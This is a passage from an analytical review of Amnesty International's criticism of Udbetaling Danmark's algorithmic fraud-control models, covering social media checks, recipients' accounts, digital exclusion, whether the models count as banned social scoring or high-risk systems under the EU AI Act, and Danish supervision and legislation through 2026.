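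UDK's control work on its own benefits cost DKK 58 million in 2023 and brought in DKK 114 million, about 0.04% of the DKK 262 billion it paid out. If SFI's estimate is roughly right, most wrong payments go undetected. The authorities could cite this as a reason for more control, or Amnesty as evidence that the intrusion achieves little. It would make more sense to judge each control separately, since the share of opened cases that bring in no revenue ranges from 54% to 90% across the controls.

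### Social media and location data

Amnesty writes that UDK and the municipalities use social media both to identify suspects and to investigate them. The evidence for investigation is much stronger than the evidence for identification. UDK says that caseworkers may visit public profiles, but only in individual cases, and that the Joint Data Unit has no legal authority to use social media data. An official in Aalborg told Amnesty that municipal staff look at Facebook and Instagram to see whether two parents live together, and take screenshots for possible use in an interview. Nothing suggests that a model examines the profiles.

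Amnesty cites a 2019 investigation by the broadcaster DR, which found that all but three of 93 municipal control teams used social media to check on benefit recipients. These checks can lead to mistakes. Vejen municipality concluded from a woman's Facebook posts that she was living with her boyfriend and told her to repay DKK 12,500. The National Appeals Board overturned the decision because the relationship was not like a marriage. People with disabilities told Amnesty that the checks make recipients afraid to post photographs of themselves and others.

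At least one municipality has rules for this use of social media, so Amnesty's description of it as "unregulated" is too strong there. Københavns Kommune forbids staff to collect information from closed profiles and allows them to use open ones only when necessary to comply with the law and establish the facts of a case.

The dispute over location data is partly about what the term means. Amnesty, citing the newspaper *Politiken*, reports that UDK uses geolocation data to check whether recipients live in Denmark, although the headline of the cited article is about the tax authorities. UDK denies using electronic tracking, such as data from Google or phone companies. It says its location data consist of entries in the civil and business registers and people's contacts with municipalities and regions, presumably the health-card use that Halsboe-Jørgensen described.

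The "regional contact" input in "Really Single" may be the same information. If so, a model does use rough location data, but not data on people's movements. The EU ruling that Amnesty cites against geolocation concerned data from electronic communications, so it probably does not apply to a registered address or a health card.

### What recipients told Amnesty

The interviews and focus groups contain much stronger evidence about municipal caseworkers than about UDK's models. A representative of Dansk Handicap Foundation, a disability organisation, described a meeting at which seven people questioned one of its members about early retirement. They asked whether the member was "absolutely sure" of having the disease and whether medicine might help. The representative also said that a caseworker in another case had suggested a double leg amputee's disability was temporary.

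Zahra, a refugee from Iraq with injuries from an explosion, said her municipality made her spend four years in work placements before it granted her early retirement. She had undergone 13 operations, and the noise of a lawn mower and a sewing machine hurt her ears. Another participant said municipalities may place a social worker in someone's home for a week or two, following the person even into the shower, to decide how much personal assistance to provide.

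Some of these accounts are second-hand, and several come from people who represent the foundation. But a municipal social worker gave a similar account. Her municipality contacts families of children with disabilities once a year to review their benefits. She said, "We call it a follow-up, but in reality, it is control".

All of these are checks on applications or continuing entitlement, and none of the accounts includes a flag from a model. The same is true of what one participant called "sheet looking", in which a municipality acts on a neighbour's report and asks a single parent or pensioner how many people are in the bed. She called it common knowledge but gave no specific case. Københavns Kommune says it does not make control visits to people's homes or carry out systematic observation, though other municipalities may have different rules.

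One participant also said that private insurers hire detectives to follow people, and that this affects everyone who receives anything from UDK. UDK replied that the Joint Data Unit uses no detectives and does not cooperate with insurance companies. Amnesty's text attributes the practice to insurers, so the accounts conflict only over whether it affects everyone who receives anything from UDK.

One participant compared the checks to having a gun pointed at them, and another said many members of the foundation suffer from depression because of the questioning. People with disabilities receive some of the benefits that "Really Single" and "Model Abroad" check, so a fraud investigation could add to this pressure.

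Amnesty proposes that municipalities rely on medical records, which it considers the least intrusive way to assess entitlement. This would avoid some humiliating questions, but a diagnosis may not show how much help someone needs at home.

### Digital exclusion

People normally have to apply for UDK's benefits online, receive letters through a digital mailbox and identify themselves with MitID, the national digital ID. In Amnesty's survey with LOKK, which represents 46 shelters, 28% of the caseworkers who replied said women in the shelters lacked the necessary technology, such as internet access, a computer or a digital ID. If each of the 25 centres that took part sent one reply, 28% is seven caseworkers. The result shows that the problem exists in some shelters, but not how many women it affects.

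A man with multiple sclerosis cannot use a smartphone or see the six-digit number on his code reader, so someone else has to read it to him. Other people with disabilities said they must share their codes with five or six assistants a week, and with about 50 over a lifetime. One feared that someone could steal his identity several times a day.

STAR, the agency that replied for the employment ministry, said that people with disabilities and others who have difficulties can get help or an exemption. Amnesty says UDK and the municipalities are strict in practice. The employment ministry's review of UDK supports part of Amnesty's criticism. The ministry found that some of UDK's communication did not meet the legal requirements for web accessibility because several schemes still depended on old IT systems, and it asked the board for a progress report.

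None of this involves a fraud-control model, but the two problems could be connected, because someone who struggles to report a change of address or income online may receive the wrong payment and then come to the control team's attention. In UDK's own survey, 82% of users were satisfied in 2023, but only 63% were satisfied that all its communication was easy to understand.

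## Whether the models are banned social scoring, and what the authorities have done

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, however accurate the AI is. Amnesty argues that UDK's models fall under the ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c), which took effect on 2 February 2025, less than three months after Amnesty published its report. The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines include several examples about benefit fraud, so both sides' arguments can now be tested against them. They are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

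### The elements of the ban

Article 5(1)(c) covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time" based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The score must also lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that either takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

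UDK's models seem to meet the first few elements of the ban. UDK confirms that it uses machine learning. The Commission counts a ranking as a score, and the Joint Data Unit ranks cases by how much "wonder" they deserve. The Commission's list of personal characteristics includes income, family situation and household members. According to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's guidance, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der foretager social bedømmelse* (2025), most AI systems that assess people will meet the element on behaviour and characteristics.

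On the time element, Amnesty points out that UDK reruns the models every month. The Commission looks mainly at whether the data cover a period of time, rather than a one-off rating in a single context. Inputs such as past cohabitation and travel in and out of Denmark probably meet that test too.

Udbetaling Danmark replied that it does no profiling to predict or counter future behaviour. This is a weak defence under Article 5(1)(c), which also covers classifying people by characteristics they already have. The reply would matter more under Article 5(1)(d), which Amnesty does not rely on. That provision bans predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The Commission reads the ban as mainly forward-looking and as excluding predictions of administrative offences.

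Amnesty argues that the models produce social scores because a person's likelihood of committing fraud is a measure of their trustworthiness. Amnesty doesn't need to show this, because Article 5(1)(c) does not require a score to measure trustworthiness.

### Whether a flag counts as unfavourable treatment

UDK's strongest factual point is that caseworkers, not models, decide whether to stop a benefit. If only losing a benefit counted as harmful treatment, this might put the models outside the ban.

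But the Commission defines "unfavourable" treatment as treating someone less favourably than others, and does not require any particular harm. Its example is people whom an authority singles out for extra inspections on suspicion of fraud. On this reading, UDK treats a recipient unfavourably when it investigates them because of a flag, even if it finds nothing.

The score must also cause the treatment, though it need not be the only cause. The Commission says the AI output must play a "sufficiently important role". The model's role in a decision to stop a benefit may be too small, because the caseworker has to establish the facts independently. Its role in the decision to investigate is much larger, because UDK's control team would probably never have looked at most of the people in the "Really Single" cases without the model.

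### Whether the data and the treatment are justified

Amnesty argues that detecting fraud with these data uses them in an unrelated context, since different government departments collected them for other purposes. This argument is too broad, because it would apply to almost any merger of registers, including one that checks a pensioner's income against tax records.

The Commission's test is narrower. It asks whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose of the evaluation, or whether the authority uses them in a way that leads to generalised surveillance. Its main example is a welfare agency that estimates the probability of fraud among recipients of household allowances. The agency may not rely on unconnected characteristics, but it may use lawfully collected data that are relevant to allocating the benefit. Three of the Commission's examples of prohibited scoring come close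 to UDK's work:

| Benefit in the example | Data the authority uses | Closest known inputs in UDK's models |
|---|---|---|
| Household allowances | Spouse's nationality or ethnic origin, internet connection, social media, performance at work | Citizenship and "unknown spouse" in "Model Abroad" |
| Child benefit | Low income, dual nationality, social behaviour | Income in "Really Single", citizenship in "Model Abroad" |
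| Student housing grants | Internet connection, family status, education | Marital status and past cohabitation in "Really Single" |

The resemblance is weaker than it looks for "Really Single". Family status may be a poor indicator of whether a student is cheating on a housing grant, but it determines whether a pensioner is entitled to the supplement for single people. Pay and contract length are relevant to maternity benefit, so "Fictitious Employment" also seems fairly unlikely to count as social scoring on this ground. The size of someone's home is less obviously connected to whether they have a partner.

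"Model Abroad" is the model most likely to fall under the ban. UDK can argue that citizenship has some connection to whether a person has moved abroad, whereas a spouse's nationality has no such connection to a household allowance. But the Commission clearly regards nationality as a suspicious input in fraud models, and it is hard to predict how a court would see it. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen gives a similar example in its guidance, but mentions only ethnicity, not nationality. UDK doesn't use data on ethnicity, so a Danish official who read only the Danish guidance might see less of a problem.

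The ban also covers treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. In the child benefit example, which the Commission compares to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authority inspects people's files and in many cases stops their benefits, demands repayment and refuses them standard debt arrangements. Many families end up deep in debt. Amnesty's evidence doesn't show that UDK's models have led to anything comparable. UDK's case is weaker where most investigations find nothing, as with "Model Abroad". But authorities could hardly investigate anyone if every investigation that found nothing counted as disproportionate.

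UDK also argues in its defence that its controls have a clearly defined purpose, are proportionate and comply with EU and national law. The Commission exempts lawful evaluation for a specific purpose and says that fraud detection is not prohibited in itself. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the guidelines in the same way. However, the Commission gives most weight to laws that specify which data are relevant, such as the EU's rules on consumer credit. Section 12 of the Udbetaling Danmark Act allows UDK to merge only "necessary" non-sensitive data, but UDK decides what is necessary, so complying with the section is weaker evidence that a particular input is justified.

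If a supervisor checked the models, UDK and ATP would have to show that the data are relevant and the treatment proportionate. Their short reply to Amnesty gave no detailed evidence of either. They don't have to give Amnesty the proof they would have to give a supervisor, but without it the question remains open.

Amnesty is probably right that the models produce scores and that a flag can lead to unfavourable treatment, but it has not shown that all four models are banned. The case against "Model Abroad" is serious, the cases against "Really Single" and "Fictitious Employment" are weaker, and there is almost no basis for judging "Unusual Sickness Absence", because UDK blacked out its inputs. A model that falls outside the ban can still break equality or data protection law, as Amnesty points out.

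### The high-risk category

Amnesty argues that even if the models aren't banned, they are high-risk systems, which the AI Act permits under strict conditions. Annex III lists AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. Amnesty concedes that the text doesn't specify whether this includes fraud detection.

The models probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that merely prepare for a human assessment, but not those that profile people, so it would probably not help UDK to argue that its models only choose cases for people to examine. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects, including a person's economic situation, behaviour or location, and it does not require a prediction about the future. Annex III also explicitly exempts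 the detection of financial fraud in its entry on credit scoring, but not in its entry on public benefits. UDK did not tell Amnesty which category it thinks the models fall into.

If the models count as high-risk, their developer, probably ATP, would have to manage their risks throughout their life, document how they work and use sufficiently representative data. ATP might struggle to show that the training data for "Fictitious Employment" were representative enough, because they covered so few cases. The authority using the models would have to ensure competent human oversight, register them in an EU database and assess their effects on fundamental rights before first using them. Amnesty notes that the Act does not explicitly require the authority to stop if the assessment is negative.

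Amnesty writes that these provisions will not apply until 2 August 2030, but under the transitional rule in Article 111, that deadline covers only high-risk systems that public authorities are already using when the duties begin. The duties apply sooner to new systems and to old ones whose design changes significantly. They were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for Annex III systems to December 2027 at the latest, while keeping the 2030 deadline. UDK could therefore have more time to comply if it leaves an old model alone than if it redesigns it. The social scoring ban has no such transition period.

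### Who supervises UDK

The employment ministry, UDK's board and the data protection authority all have some responsibility for UDK. Amnesty says none of them adequately supervises the models.

UDK's board reports to the ministry on data protection every year, but the ministry told Amnesty that it does not supervise day-to-day operations. STAR considers this adequate because the board and parliament can ask for more information at any time. UDK adds that it has internal and external audits, and that the National Appeals Board and the data protection authority follow its work.

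According to Folketinget's *DIU Alm.del* (2023), a government answer to a parliamentary committee, the board is responsible for ensuring that register mergers comply with the law. But officials at UDK/ATP told Amnesty International that ATP writes the rules on data protection, data security and ethics, and that the board "can't really do much about that". If they are right, the board is responsible for the legality of the mergers but has little power over these rules. In a second answer, from June 2023 and also in Folketinget's *DIU Alm.del* (2023), the employment ministry's view is that UDK itself must continually assess whether its mergers are necessary and not too intrusive, which makes UDK the main judge of whether its own mergers are proportionate.

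Amnesty is less convincing when it reports that the data protection authority can only step in after an inquiry or complaint, because the GDPR also lets such authorities investigate on their own initiative. That limit would be a serious gap, since people rarely know that an algorithm selected them. Amnesty itself asks the authority to use its Article 58 powers to order UDK to hand over its impact assessments. The authority seems to have had enough power to examine the models, though it may have lacked the staff or the will.

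UDK's internal checks also seem weak. In January 2024 an official told Amnesty that UDK wants its models to find roughly the same share of real fraud and error cases in each demographic group. It is unclear how UDK could measure this without the demographic data it says it lacks. Amnesty also objects that the target doesn't cover false positives, which could still affect some groups more than others.

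The control units in Aarhus, Aalborg, Ishøj and Copenhagen told Amnesty that their caseworkers receive no training on bias or discrimination. ATP mentioned only guidelines and GDPR training. It also said it has no data protection or human rights requirements for the IT company NNIT because NNIT does not carry out the controls. That reason is odd because NNIT helped to build some of the models.

### What flagged people are told

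Copenhagen gave Amnesty its template for the letter sent when a register merger leads to a case about where someone lives. The letter tells recipients that a "registry comparison" selected them, names the Joint Data Unit and explains that the unit combined information from several public registers. It invites them to send evidence such as a lease or bank statement, but does not say which criteria led to their selection. An official said recipients often phone to ask what a register merger is.

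Amnesty concludes that flagged people do not know about the semi-automated process. The letter shows that this conclusion is too strong, at least in Copenhagen, though few people would guess from the letter that a statistical model might be involved.

Danish administrative law requires an authority to tell people about unfavourable facts and hear their side before deciding against them, but it does not require the authority to disclose that an algorithm started the case. The facts matter more than the algorithm to someone who only wants to keep a benefit, but a person who suspects that UDK chose them because of their citizenship needs to know how the selection worked. The AI Act would help if the models are high-risk, because Article 26 requires authorities to inform people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

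### Amnesty's demands

Amnesty wants the authorities to pause the system until there is enough evidence to assess it fully, including whether it is social scoring. It also wants a binding ban on using citizenship, nationality, "foreign affiliation" or proxies for them in fraud scores. Other demands include telling people when an algorithm has flagged them, publishing the models' inputs, commissioning independent impact assessments and creating an independent authority to supervise UDK and ATP.

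The demand for independent assessments is the easiest to defend, because an assessor could work confidentially. Publishing every input is harder to reconcile with UDK's concern about fraudsters.

The ban on proxies would be much more disruptive than a ban on citizenship alone, because "Model Abroad" could hardly work without data on property, bank accounts and travel abroad. Amnesty may think this disruption is justified, but it does not say how UDK should then find people who have moved away. A pause would also cost money, though a modest amount compared with UDK's total payments.

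### What happened after publication

In a brief government response on 6 December 2024, the employment minister, Halsboe-Jørgensen, forwarded UDK's statement to parliament's employment committee. She noted UDK's assurances about location and sensitive data, but announced no inquiry, pause or change to the models. UDK announced no changes in its statement either.

Four days later, in *Use of artificial intelligence and social scoring by Danish social security authority*, two Green members of the European Parliament, Ohisalo and Søvndal (2024), asked the Commission whether UDK's system complied with the AI Act and whether UDK had adequately assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights. The duty to make that assessment had not yet taken effect. The members also asked for a clearer definition of social scoring. Europaudvalget, the Danish parliament's European affairs committee, passed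 on the Commission's answer in March 2025 in a note, *Kommissionens svar på spørgsmål stillet af medlem af Europa-Parlamentet Villy Søvndal* (2025). By then the Commission had published its guidelines, which addressed the request for a definition in general terms.

Denmark also had to name authorities to enforce the AI Act. Folketingstidende's *97. møde* (2024), a parliamentary agenda from May 2024, before Amnesty's report came out, lists a proposal by Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen of the Socialist People's Party to create an independent supervisor under the data protection authority, and another to make public authorities' algorithms more open. The law that parliament passed in 2025 instead divided enforcement among Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the data protection authority and the courts administration. Denmark was early in choosing its authorities. On 1 April 2025 the digitalisation minister, Stage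 (2025), in *L 154*, told a committee that only Malta was known to have made a final choice.

This law makes Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, a government agency, a supervisor for banned AI practices, but it doesn't create the dedicated, independent authority that Amnesty wanted for UDK and ATP. In September 2026, the agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, including some in telemarketing (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). No inspection of whether UDK's models amount to social scoring is publicly known. The ombudsman's criticism of UDK in 2025 concerned access to documents, not whether the models were lawful.

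The data protection authority has become more active on AI in general. Computerworld's *Disse offentlige myndigheders brug af AI er kommet under lup* (2026) reported on 5 November that the regulator was questioning two public authorities about their use of AI. The article's introduction says the questions cover data protection and employees' rights but does not name the two authorities, so it is unclear whether UDK is one of them.

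In June 2026 Amnesty called for a ban on risk profiling, going further than the pause it asked for in 2024. The government is instead proposing to give public authorities a general legal basis to develop and use AI when they process personal data in their work, in a draft law it sent out for consultation in September. In Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026), David Ulrik Kristiansen, founder of Mimer Cybersecurity, called the draft dangerous and said it "invites illegal practice". The main criticism is that the draft does not say clearly enough how people are to stay in control.

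Marie Pallesgaard Vithen, deputy chair of the social workers' union, sees opportunities in the technology but also warns about the law, according to Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026). AI could help caseworkers with anything from administrative tasks to recommending the next step in a case. Computerworld's *Lovforslag klar* (2026) reported on 11 November that the bill for Denmark's new AI law was ready.

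The law may make less difference to UDK than to other authorities, since UDK already has its own legal basis for merging registers and using the results to select cases. A general permission to use AI would also do little to protect UDK from the social scoring ban. The Commission's guidelines suggest that specifying which data a fraud model may use, and why they are relevant, would protect it better.
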